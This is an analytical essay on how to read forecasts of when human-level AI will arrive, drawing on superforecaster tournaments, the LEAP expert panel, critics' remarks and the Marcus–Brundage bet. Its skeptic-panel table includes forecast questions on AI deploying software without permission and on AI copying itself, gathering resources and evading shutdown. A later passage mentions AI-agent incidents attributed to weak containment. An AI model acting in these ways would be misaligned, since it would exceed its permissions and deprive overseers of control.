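Hadshar put some of the superforecasters' tournament forecasts into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. The result was about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 35% by 2070. Superforecasters never stated these figures, so it would be a mistake to quote the 3% by 2030 as their opinion. The 2070 figure is roughly nine times the 3.8% they gave when asked about transformative AI directly. Cotra defines it as software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution,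 which does not require 15% growth, so the two aren't quite comparable. Superforecasters may also have doubted that computing power alone would be enough. Cotra expected the model to overestimate the chances in the very short term, when data, testing or regulation could cause delays.

### The teams' reasons for early and late dates

Each XPT team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. One team traced its main disagreement to how much history people looked at. Members who extrapolated from the previous year or two expected rapid progress, and a few had median dates less than ten years away. Others looked back over about 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions had failed.

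Forecasters who argued for early dates began with the models of 2022. Language and image generators had surprised most observers, and DeepMind's Gato had shown that a single system could handle quite different tasks. Some took seriously the scaling hypothesis, which holds that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs. Others deferred to people who had studied the question for longer, or noted that the Metaculus median for weak AGI had moved six years closer that year. One team warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

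Forecasters who favored late dates doubted that deep learning could get to AGI without a new idea. They noted that earlier methods had improved quickly and then reached a limit, and that the trend can't show when progress will flatten because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. They expected data to run short, because most human behavior has never been digitized, and money as well. One team calculated that if spending on computing power kept growing at its earlier rate, it would pass the total budgets of the biggest companies by about 2024. Forecasters also thought regulation, war or sabotage could cause further delay. One team added an argument it attributed to Bostrom, that we may be living in a simulation whose operators would prevent us from building full AI.

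Forecasters who favored early dates pointed out that AI had often reached milestones ahead of expert forecasts, while those who favored late dates pointed out that forecasts of AGI had repeatedly predicted it too soon. Both can be true, because the milestones were mostly narrow tasks. The underlying disagreement was about whether success at many narrow tasks adds up to general ability, and the historical record could not settle that in 2022.

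Some arguments for late dates better support uncertainty. If AGI needs a scientific breakthrough, and breakthroughs are extremely hard to predict, as one team wrote, it might come in 2080 or in 2027. Someone who believes this should spread their probability widely, including some on the next ten years.

### The skeptic panel of 2023

The XPT is better known for its forecasts of disaster. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For any catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The two groups argued for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

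To find out why, the institute ran its adversarial collaboration between "skeptics" and people concerned about AI risk in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. The eleven skeptics, mostly superforecasters, are the closest thing to a panel of declared skeptics. The median skeptic spent 80 hours over eight weeks on reading, forecasting and debate.

The organizers chose the skeptics because they had given extinction from AI a chance of less than 1% in the XPT and had argued well for that estimate, not because they had late timelines. Several skeptics said they were also worried about AI, and one called a 1% risk "a high risk".

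The table shows each group's median estimates, first for the two long-range questions about AI's arrival and economic effect, then for some of the questions about what AI would do by 2030.

| Event | By | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains ("powerful AI") | 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World output rises more than 15% above its previous peak in one year | 2070 | 2% | 43% |
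| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 2030 | 70% | 65% |
| AI provides the key steps in solving a famous mathematics problem from a set list | 2030 | 20% | 10% |
| AI forecasts better than the median of ten superforecasters | 2030 | 19% | 33% |
| A robot assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | 2030 | 5% | 20% |
| AI writes better AI-writing software and deploys it, both without permission | 2030 | 2% | 10% |
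| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 2030 | 1% | 25% |

Rosenberg and colleagues report no estimate for powerful AI within ten years, and the skeptics' estimate of 90% by 2100 isn't enough to work one out. It would imply about a 26% chance within ten years if AI that hadn't yet arrived were equally likely to arrive in any given year, but almost no chance if the skeptics thought it very unlikely to arrive before the 2060s.

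The skeptics' 90% for powerful AI by 2100 helps to explain the superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070 in the follow-up survey. The two forecasts concern different events. Powerful AI only has to outperform people at cognitive work, in the judgment of more than 60% of a panel of economists, and it doesn't have to be cheap or do physical work. If the events were the same, AGI would have to be unlikely by 2070 and nearly certain thirty years later. The comparison isn't clean, because the two groups were different people and the skeptics had seen GPT-4. Still, the gap is what one would expect if superforecasters doubted the replacement of all labor much more than they doubted machine intelligence.

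The questions about 2030 can set an upper limit on the probabilities for the harder definitions. If machines could do every task, they could assemble a model car, so a skeptic who gave a 5% chance of a robot doing so by 2030 should give HLMI by 2030 no more than 5%. This limit is rough, because participants spent only about ten minutes on most of these questions and opinions varied widely even among the skeptics. One skeptic, under the alias Flint, gave the robot 75%.

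The skeptics, who doubted that AI would kill everyone, were slightly more optimistic than the concerned group about AI progress in coding and mathematics. The two groups disagreed more on questions about robots, AI acting without permission or an economic boom.

The same division appears in the two groups' answers about when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never". The skeptics thus expected powerful AI this century but thought it would take charge some 350 years later, if at all. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this gap among the topics that need more research.

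In comments and follow-up interviews, skeptics said that the last 5% of cognitive tasks might include many of the important ones, much as rare situations have held back self-driving cars. They also said that robots might lag far behind software, and that societies might decide not to use powerful AI or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would have been developed but not widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Two skeptics expected limited gains from training on text and said they would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as people do.

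## Reading the expert panel's forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The superforecasters of 2022 made their estimates before ChatGPT was released. In June 2025 the same institute began surveying forecasters about AI every month through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026, the experts' answers implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is the panel's clearest figure for human-level AI. The panel's first report also gave a figure of 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030, but this turned out not to be a probability.

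### Who is on the panel

The institute described the panel's design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on the early results. It plans to keep surveying the panel until 2028. The experts in the first three waves were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part.

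The institute chose the experts for their standing rather than for their doubts about AI. For example, 54 of the 68 economists are professors, and 20 of the industry people work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The economists and the industry people answered much alike. When the institute compared pairs of expert groups on questions about AI progress, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. So the skeptics in LEAP are the people in every group who forecast the least progress, not the members of any one profession.

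Each wave has its own subject, and AGI comes up only occasionally. The institute wants to score everyone's accuracy, which is difficult for something as vague as the general level of AI progress. For questions like that, panelists forecast what the panel itself will say later. This makes the answers possible to score but also easy to misreport.

### A 23% that was not a probability

In the first wave, in summer 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the "moderate" scenario, it is an effective collaborator. In the "rapid" scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outdoes any freelance software engineer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, and contrasted this with AI company leaders' predictions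 of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

Panelists forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI. They did not forecast the probability of each scenario. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow", which leaves about half for "moderate".

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 10% to say so if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, so she should answer 26%, even though she puts the chance of rapid progress at 20%. This is her best answer because the institute penalizes the square of the error. If it penalized the absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, the share she thinks most likely.

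The same answer can also come from different beliefs. One forecaster might answer 23% because they are sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Another might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid.

To recover a probability *p* from an expected share *s*, one has to know the share *a* that would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and the share *b* that would choose it if progress were not:

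*p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose 90% would choose "rapid" in a rapid world (*a*) and 10% would choose it otherwise (*b*). With *s* at 23%, *p* is then about 16%. Raising *b* to 20% lowers *p* to 4%. If *a* is instead 70% and *b* is zero, *p* is 33%. Nobody asked the panelists for *a* and *b*, so we can't tell from the survey which of these estimates is closest.

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, first noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal analyzed it in detail there. titotal doubts that most panelists answered the question as written. The question, including its three scenarios, was three and a half pages long and ended without a reminder of what to forecast. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading the question. The 23% is therefore probably an average of some panelists' expected shares and others' probabilities, and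 no formula can separate them now.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, but it defended the design. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, argued that a forecast of the panel's verdict is useful because it filters out the quirks of individual members and because the institute can reward accuracy. Karger also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on many other questions. Both points are fair, but the 23% is still not a probability of the rapid scenario. titotal suggested asking panelists directly for the chance of each scenario and adding separate, scoreable questions about how the panel will vote.

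### How slow was the slow scenario?

The correction did not address another of Bouchard's complaints. The slow scenario already includes AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots that can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of all this by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. Even optimists seemed to expect the robots later. The median Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, and the Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas, known for bullish forecasts, expected one around 2035. If the least ambitious option already assumes this much progress, panelists may treat it as a minimum and shift all their answers toward faster progress.

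One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the *best match*, so anyone who expected less than the slow scenario should still choose it. Some panelists had said that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The reply answers the logical part of the complaint, since "slow" covers every disappointing outcome, but the three descriptions could still have shifted panelists' sense of what is normal. Bouchard's case is strongest on robots and weaker on software, where the slow scenario already looks modest.

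The best-match rule also applies to the rapid scenario, so a world that falls well short of the rapid description still counts as rapid if it is closer to that description than to the moderate one. Even a correctly measured probability of the rapid scenario would therefore be higher than the probability that everything in its description comes true.

### Better estimates of rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the same three scenarios to a separate sample between October 2025 and February 2026. This time respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match, and their answers had to add up to 100%. They were still forecasting the panel's judgment, so someone who distrusts expert panels might give a different probability for progress itself.

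On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0% probability, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. LEAP's own panelists answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. The table shows the median probability of the rapid scenario by 2030 in each survey, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Group | Separate sample | LEAP panelists |
|---|---|---|
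| Economists | 10% (7–20%) | 20% (10–30%) |
| AI industry and policy experts | 15% (5–20%) | 23% (12–30%) |
| Computer scientists | not surveyed | 15% (10–25%) |
| Superforecasters | 10% (5–15%) | 15% (10–28%) |
| Public | 19% (5–25%) | 20% (15–29%) |

LEAP's experts gave higher probabilities than the separate sample. Karger and colleagues suggest that the mix of people or the timing could explain this. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the separate sample but only 23% in LEAP, which would help explain the gap if economists were unusually doubtful. But the median for economists alone was also twice as high in LEAP, at 20% compared with 10%, so the mix of professions can't fully explain the gap. Timing might, because many people in the separate sample could have answered months earlier. The two surveys may also have attracted different kinds of economist. The separate survey took about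 eight hours, and only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed it.

The low end of the table matters most for skeptics. Three-quarters of LEAP's superforecasters gave the rapid scenario at least a 10% chance, and three-quarters of the superforecasters in the separate sample gave it at least 5%. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030, which was about five years away when they answered. In 2022, the typical superforecaster gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. The questions differ too much to show how far forecasters changed their minds, but those who find rapid progress unlikely no longer seem to treat its probability as negligible.

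The study also shows why an economist's doubts about growth are a poor guide to their views on AI progress. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2020s, close to its recent rate, and by only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s even if AI progress were rapid. Among all the experts, whether AI progress was rapid or slower accounted for only about 5% of the variance in growth forecasts. They disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

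### Dates for AGI, with a condition attached

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI by name, defining it as affordable commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at most non-physical work. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then gave dates assuming that this would happen.

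The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 0.8 accounts for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
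| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

A straight line between the experts' overall figures for 2050 and 2065 implies an even chance of AGI by about 2057, not 2050. The condition makes less absolute difference for earlier years, but it still lowers the chance by 2039 from one in four to one in five. The chance by the end of 2036, ten years from now, must be lower still.

Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, with a slightly earlier median of 2047 if it does arrive by then, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%. The institute's summary of the wave doesn't give the year by which they put the chance at 25%. If their forecast had the same shape as the experts', with each wait shortened in proportion, that year would be about 2037, but this is an inference, not a panel forecast. Either way, superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than the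 experts do, although they did in 2022.

Two features of the question could make these dates later than panelists' dates for the technology itself. A large panel might be slow to agree that AGI exists, as might Bostrom in the 2022 question. And a footnote in the institute's summary describes the bar as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so anyone who had that version in mind would have given a later date. The institute plans to run LEAP only until 2028, so it would have to bring the panel back to find out whether most panelists agreed in 2039.

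### Why 20% by 2039 is approximate

The 80% and the 25% are both medians, and they needn't belong to the same person. Multiplying them gives the forecast of an imaginary panelist who is typical in both respects. The median of everyone's own products can be quite different, as it is for these three invented panelists:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, if before 2100 | By 2039 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
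| A | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| C | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 8% |

The product of the medians is 20%, but the typical panelist gives only 8%. With other answers the error can run the other way.

The product of the two medians is exact if the panelists most confident of AGI this century also expect it soonest, because the same panelist is then in the middle on both answers. This pattern is plausible, since someone who thinks AGI is close will usually also think it likely by 2100. But it is unlikely to hold perfectly, so the published medians support nothing more precise than "roughly 20%". The institute could give the exact figure by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

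The AGI dates don't fit well with the scenarios. In February the median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that the rapid-progress scenario would best describe AI by the end of 2030. About two months later, the experts' answers implied a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If the rapid-progress scenario always included AGI, their probability of AGI by the end of 2030 would have to be at least 20%.

The best-match rule probably explains some of this, because a world can be closest to "rapid" without a system that beats strong professionals in every desk job. The three-scenario format may explain more, because people may feel that each named outcome deserves a reasonable share of the probability, whereas when asked for a year they can choose one as late as they like. The AGI question is the better guide to the probability of human-level AI, since it specifies a capability and leaves the date open. The scenario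 figures are better evidence of how many panelists take very fast progress seriously.

### How opinions have moved since 2025

Wave 8 also repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will have become by 2040. Panelists answered on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for events like the rise of humans.

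Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average barely changed, at 7.25. In 2025, superforecasters most often rated "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, and by 2026 they most often rated "technology of the century" as the most likely. Superforecasters had more to correct than the experts because, as Todd found, they and the public had underestimated recent progress most.

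Individual forecasts moved a lot in both directions, which is not visible in the averages. 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by that much, and the rest stayed within a level of their earlier forecast. This looks like a modest shift in the panel's views rather than a wholesale change. The forecasts are also about AI's *impact*, which depends on adoption and regulation as well as on what AI can do, so the change doesn't show how far anyone's date for AGI has moved.

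### What the later waves add

Most of the striking numbers from the next two waves apply only if AI progress takes a particular course. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers Wave 10 (16 June to 7 July 2026), the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress by 2030 is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. The experts consider rapid progress unlikely, so 95 is not their overall forecast. The institute's summaries of the two waves give no new date for AGI or new probability for the rapid scenario.

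Wave 9 (19 May to 10 June 2026) does contain an indirect clue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 as 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the estimate as 0.3% when no particular speed of progress is assumed.

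A consistent forecaster's overall risk is an average of the risks in the three scenarios, weighted by how likely each scenario is. If *r* is the weight on rapid progress, and the moderate scenario is at least as dangerous as the slow one, then

0.3% ≥ *r* × 1% + (1 − *r*) × 0.08%

which means that *r* is at most about 24%. The figures for 2050 are 1% if progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid and 2% overall, and they give a limit of 25%. These are medians again, and rounding alone could move the limits by several points. Still, they leave room for the 20% that LEAP's experts had given the rapid scenario in February.

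## Turning critics' statements and bets into probabilities

LEAP's panelists gave numerical forecasts. The best-known critics of current AI mostly state their views without numbers, and the people who quote them supply the numbers. A few critics have given probabilities. In 2025, Ege Erdil, who argues that AI will take decades to automate remote work, still gave a 30% chance that it would do so within ten years. Others have explained at length why today's systems fall short of human intelligence, which is a separate question from when some system will reach it.

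### Doubting a method without giving a date

In a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*).

It is tempting to read this as a 76% chance that AGI is a long way off. But the 76% is a share of people, and the finding has no year attached. Two researchers who both answer "unlikely" can hold very different views about the next ten years:

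| Chance by the end of 2036 | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling produces AGI | 15% | 2% |
| Scaling doesn't, but another method does | 30% | 1% |
| AGI by either route | 45% | 3% |

The survey answer limits only the first row. The other 24% of researchers didn't commit to an early date either, since someone can think scaling will probably work and still expect it to take forty years.

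Yann LeCun makes the same kind of argument. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up pursuing an alternative to large language models. The Chinese report *Training AI on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence* (Yang, 2026) sets out LeCun's calculation. A typical language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens. Each token is roughly a word and takes about three bytes to store, so the total is somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which adds up to about 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

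The comparison doesn't prove much by itself, because video is far more repetitive than the same amount of text, and people born blind grow up intelligent. Even if LeCun is right, he has ruled out only systems trained solely on text, and his company recently raised over $1 billion to build a different kind of system.

It is also hard to say when a method has changed so much that the criticism no longer applies. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes systems in which a language model writes many candidate answers and a second network picks the best, and he says these are "no longer pure LLMs". If a system developed from one of these reached human level in 2033, LeCun could fairly say that he had been right about pure language models, but anyone who had used his criticism to set a low probability for 2033 would have been wrong.

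Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from the results of its own actions), called language models a dead end in a September 2025 podcast interview. He objected that they imitate what people have written and don't learn from experience toward a goal. His objection is a reason to work on learning from experience, but it doesn't rule out such work succeeding soon.

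François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, said in 2024 that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing everyone into language models (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). The remark gives the length of a delay, but neither the original nor the delayed date for AGI. If AGI would otherwise have come in 2028, the delay moves it to between 2033 and 2038, and if it would have come in 2060, to between 2065 and 2070.

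Chollet made the remark in 2024, so although it reappeared in October 2026, it predates the latest models. Language models have since done well on his series of tests, including ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that kept the model's reasoning between requests. Estimating Chollet's current probability would require a newer statement from him.

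### Rules for reading a forecast in words

The ten-year chance we can take from a statement depends on what kind of statement it is.

| What the critic gives | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A year with a probability | That probability, for that year and that definition |
| A median year only | Less than 50% before that year, and no single figure without assuming a curve |
| A phrase like "quite possibly within a decade" | A wide range |
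| A claim that one method will fail | Nothing about the date |
| A bet | An upper or lower limit |
| A refusal to forecast | Nothing |

A reasonable range for a phrase like "quite possibly within a decade" is about 10% to 60%. Below 10% the phrase would be odd, and above 60% most speakers would say "probably". Someone else might choose 5% to 70%, and the phrase isn't precise enough to show which range is right. We shouldn't take the midpoint of the first range and report that the critic gives a 35% chance.

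Critics usually argue against somebody else's early date, so their statements give us an upper limit on the probability of human-level AI by an early year. That limit doesn't constrain the probability for later years. Someone who gives at most 20% by 2030 might give 90% by 2035.

The date of the original remark also matters, especially now. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude. A critic who last spoke before the autumn may have changed their mind since, in either direction.

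### LeCun's and Karpathy's decade

LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist when he spoke at the Hudson Forum in October 2024. The headline of TechCrunch's report on the talk, *Meta's AI chief says world models are key to 'human-level AI'*, includes the phrase "might be 10 years out", but LeCun's own words were less clear-cut.

LeCun described a system that plans by using a world model to predict how its actions would affect the world. He said it would take "years before we can get everything here to work, if not a decade". He also said that human-level AI could be "years to decades" away.

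Taken alone, the first remark sounds like better than even odds by 2034. But LeCun was estimating how long it would take to get one design working, and he warned that the problem was more complicated than people think. The second remark leaves room for the 2040s or later. Together, the remarks support the wide range used for verbal statements, roughly 10% to 60% by late 2034. That is still a real concession from someone known as a skeptic, and the policy researcher Helen Toner has based an argument on how short such "long" timelines have become.

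LeCun was less optimistic in 2026. In a lecture on 1 April, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that within five years "at the very best" researchers might be convinced they were on a good path, but they would not yet have reached human intelligence. His reason was that for 70 years AI has always turned out to be harder than people in the field expected.

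If even LeCun's best case excludes human-level AI by spring 2031, his probability for that date must be close to zero. He didn't say what might happen in the five years after that, so someone could believe everything he said at Brown and give either a 2% chance by 2036 or a 30% chance, with nearly all of the 30% falling after 2031. LeCun seems less hopeful than in 2024, when he allowed that his design might work within a decade, but we can't tell by how much.

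Earlier in 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, LeCun sounded even more doubtful. Asked whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). He presumably meant his lifetime. He is in his mid-sixties, so "possibly not" leaves a fair chance of superintelligence by around 2050. He might give human-level AI a much higher chance, since it is normally easier to achieve.

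LeCun's vocabulary makes this comparison less reliable than it looks. He told James Manyika, a Google executive, that he dislikes the term AGI because human intelligence is specialized. A $30 gadget, for example, can beat most people at chess. He prefers to call advanced machine intelligence "artificial super intelligence", so what he calls superintelligence may not be far above what others call human-level AI. In the same conversation, he said there was "no question" that machines would one day match people in all domains, but that they would first need a few conceptual breakthroughs. He gave no date for those.

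LeCun has spoken in public since the first of the autumn results, but about something else. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *Fortune* in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published on 1 October. LeCun blamed recent incidents with AI agents on badly designed containment and called the risks preventable. That view is compatible with human-level AI being five years away or fifty. Yang's report appeared on 30 November, ten days after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis. It describes the interview as recent but gives no recording date, so we can't count it as LeCun's response to the proof.

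In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He offered this as an intuition from long experience in the field, and it made him a skeptic by San Francisco standards.

If Karpathy meant "about a decade" as his median, he gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by late 2035. But people also use such a phrase for the year they think most likely, and the chance of arrival by then may be only about a quarter, as in Kokotajlo's forecast. So Karpathy's answer, given a year before the autumn results, supports a probability of roughly 25% to 55% by 2035. It is the most optimistic forecast from any of these critics, though he made it while arguing that other people were too optimistic.

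### Erdil's 2045 median and 30% chance by 2035

Erdil's forecast is the easiest to convert, because he gave a probability, a date and a definition. In April 2025 the former Epoch AI researcher told Patel that he expected a full replacement for remote workers around 2045. He meant a system that could do "literally everything" people do remotely. Patel's transcript has the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", although 2045 was two decades away. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Mechanize with Erdil to automate all work, expected such a system about five years earlier than Erdil did.

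The same month, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave full automation of remote work about a 30% chance within ten years (by April 2035). This estimate needs no interpretation, and the chance he gives to AI doing *most* remote work by then must be at least as high.

To arrive at the 30%, Erdil first asked how much money AI would earn if it did all remote work. He put the wages for such work at about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. He then projected when the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, would reach that level. It would take seven or eight years if revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, but centuries if it grew by the same number of dollars each year, as it roughly had since early 2023.

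Erdil thinks both of these are unrealistic and expects something in between, with growth slowing as the industry gets bigger. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew far more slowly after the dot-com boom. His median of about twenty years assumes a similar but milder slowdown. His 30% is mostly the chance that the slowdown doesn't happen.

He doesn't expect AI to speed up its own research enough to change this. Improving AI software also requires real-world data and computing power for experiments, and more simulated researchers wouldn't supply either. But he admits these arguments "are not very strong". He gave a 10% chance that software progress would accelerate tenfold for at least a few months in the following decade without much more computing power.

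The two points on his curve fit together well. If AI had the same chance each year of automating remote work, given that it hadn't already, a median of twenty years would imply a 29% chance within ten. Extending that curve to earlier dates would be a mistake, because the probability would reach 10% in 2028, only three years after he wrote, and his revenue argument makes progress that fast unlikely.

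An earlier forecast shows that someone with a very late median can still give a similar near-term probability. In 2023 Erdil debated timelines with Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra. Their medians for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, recorded in Habryka's *AI Timelines*, were 40 years for Erdil, 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. The discussion includes graphs of their full forecasts, with a warning that they aren't reliable at the early and late ends.

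Erdil said something in the debate that works better than the graph. He gave a 50% chance that a model based on computing power had captured all or most of what matters for AI progress. If it had, he said, he would more or less agree with Cotra. Cotra gave a 50% chance within 13 years, by 2036, so Erdil should have given at least

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

by 2036, plus whatever chance he allowed if the model was wrong. This is an inference from two rounded remarks, and he might not have accepted it. But it suggests that between 2023 and 2025, while his median moved from 2063 to 2045, his chance for the mid-2030s may have moved by only a few points.

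Erdil's 30% predates the autumn results by more than a year, but it isn't obvious that they should have changed it. He told Patel that AI had been good at complex reasoning from early on, as with chess, and that agency in unfamiliar settings was harder. Epoch AI makes the related point about him that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines, if they don't think the benchmarks measure what matters for human-level AI.

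Besiroglu gave Patel two examples of what would change his mind: an AI that could finish a newly released video game without having seen any guides to it, and OpenAI earning something like $500 billion. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be a great achievement, but it doesn't match either example.

### Working out the Marcus–Brundage bet

We can rarely infer what either side of a bet believes from the odds, even though both sides stand to lose something. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one side pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026, and the other pays $25,000 if there is. The post gives an "implied probability" of 16.67% (5,000 divided by 30,000), which is the probability at which the bet is fair. The person betting on a crash should accept at any higher probability, and the opponent should accept at any lower one, so 16.67% may not be either side's forecast.

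On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, agreed the terms of a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Two need an expert, such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. The last four are at the limit of human ability:

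- writing Pulitzer-caliber books;
- writing Oscar-caliber screenplays;
- making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries;
- translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Even if AI does all of the first six, Brundage needs two of these four.

A panel of judges will decide whether AI *could* do each task at modest cost, for example with a million dollars of computing power and ten weeks of someone's work, even if nobody has deployed such a system. Both men agree that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They left out physical tasks, so this result would still fall short of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

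If AI manages eight tasks, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it doesn't, Brundage donates $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Let *p* be the probability that AI manages eight. Treating the donations as ordinary winnings and losses, Brundage should accept if

2,000 × *p* ≥ 20,000 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* is at least 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. For Marcus the inequality points the other way, so his *p* is at most 91%.

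Brundage's side of the bet is a strong statement, but Marcus's is almost empty. Even someone who thought AI had an 85% chance of doing eight tasks by 2027 should have been happy to take Marcus's side, since a 15% chance of winning $20,000 is worth $3,000 on average, and an 85% chance of losing $2,000 loses only $1,700. Someone who gave AI no chance at all should have been happy to take it too. To show that he considered an early arrival unlikely, Marcus would have had to offer the long odds himself. If he had put up $20,000 against Brundage's $2,000, his *p* could be no higher than 9%.

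The two men added a note to the announcement, evidently because people had misread the odds. In it, they explain that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and advise readers "not to infer Gary's beliefs" from them.

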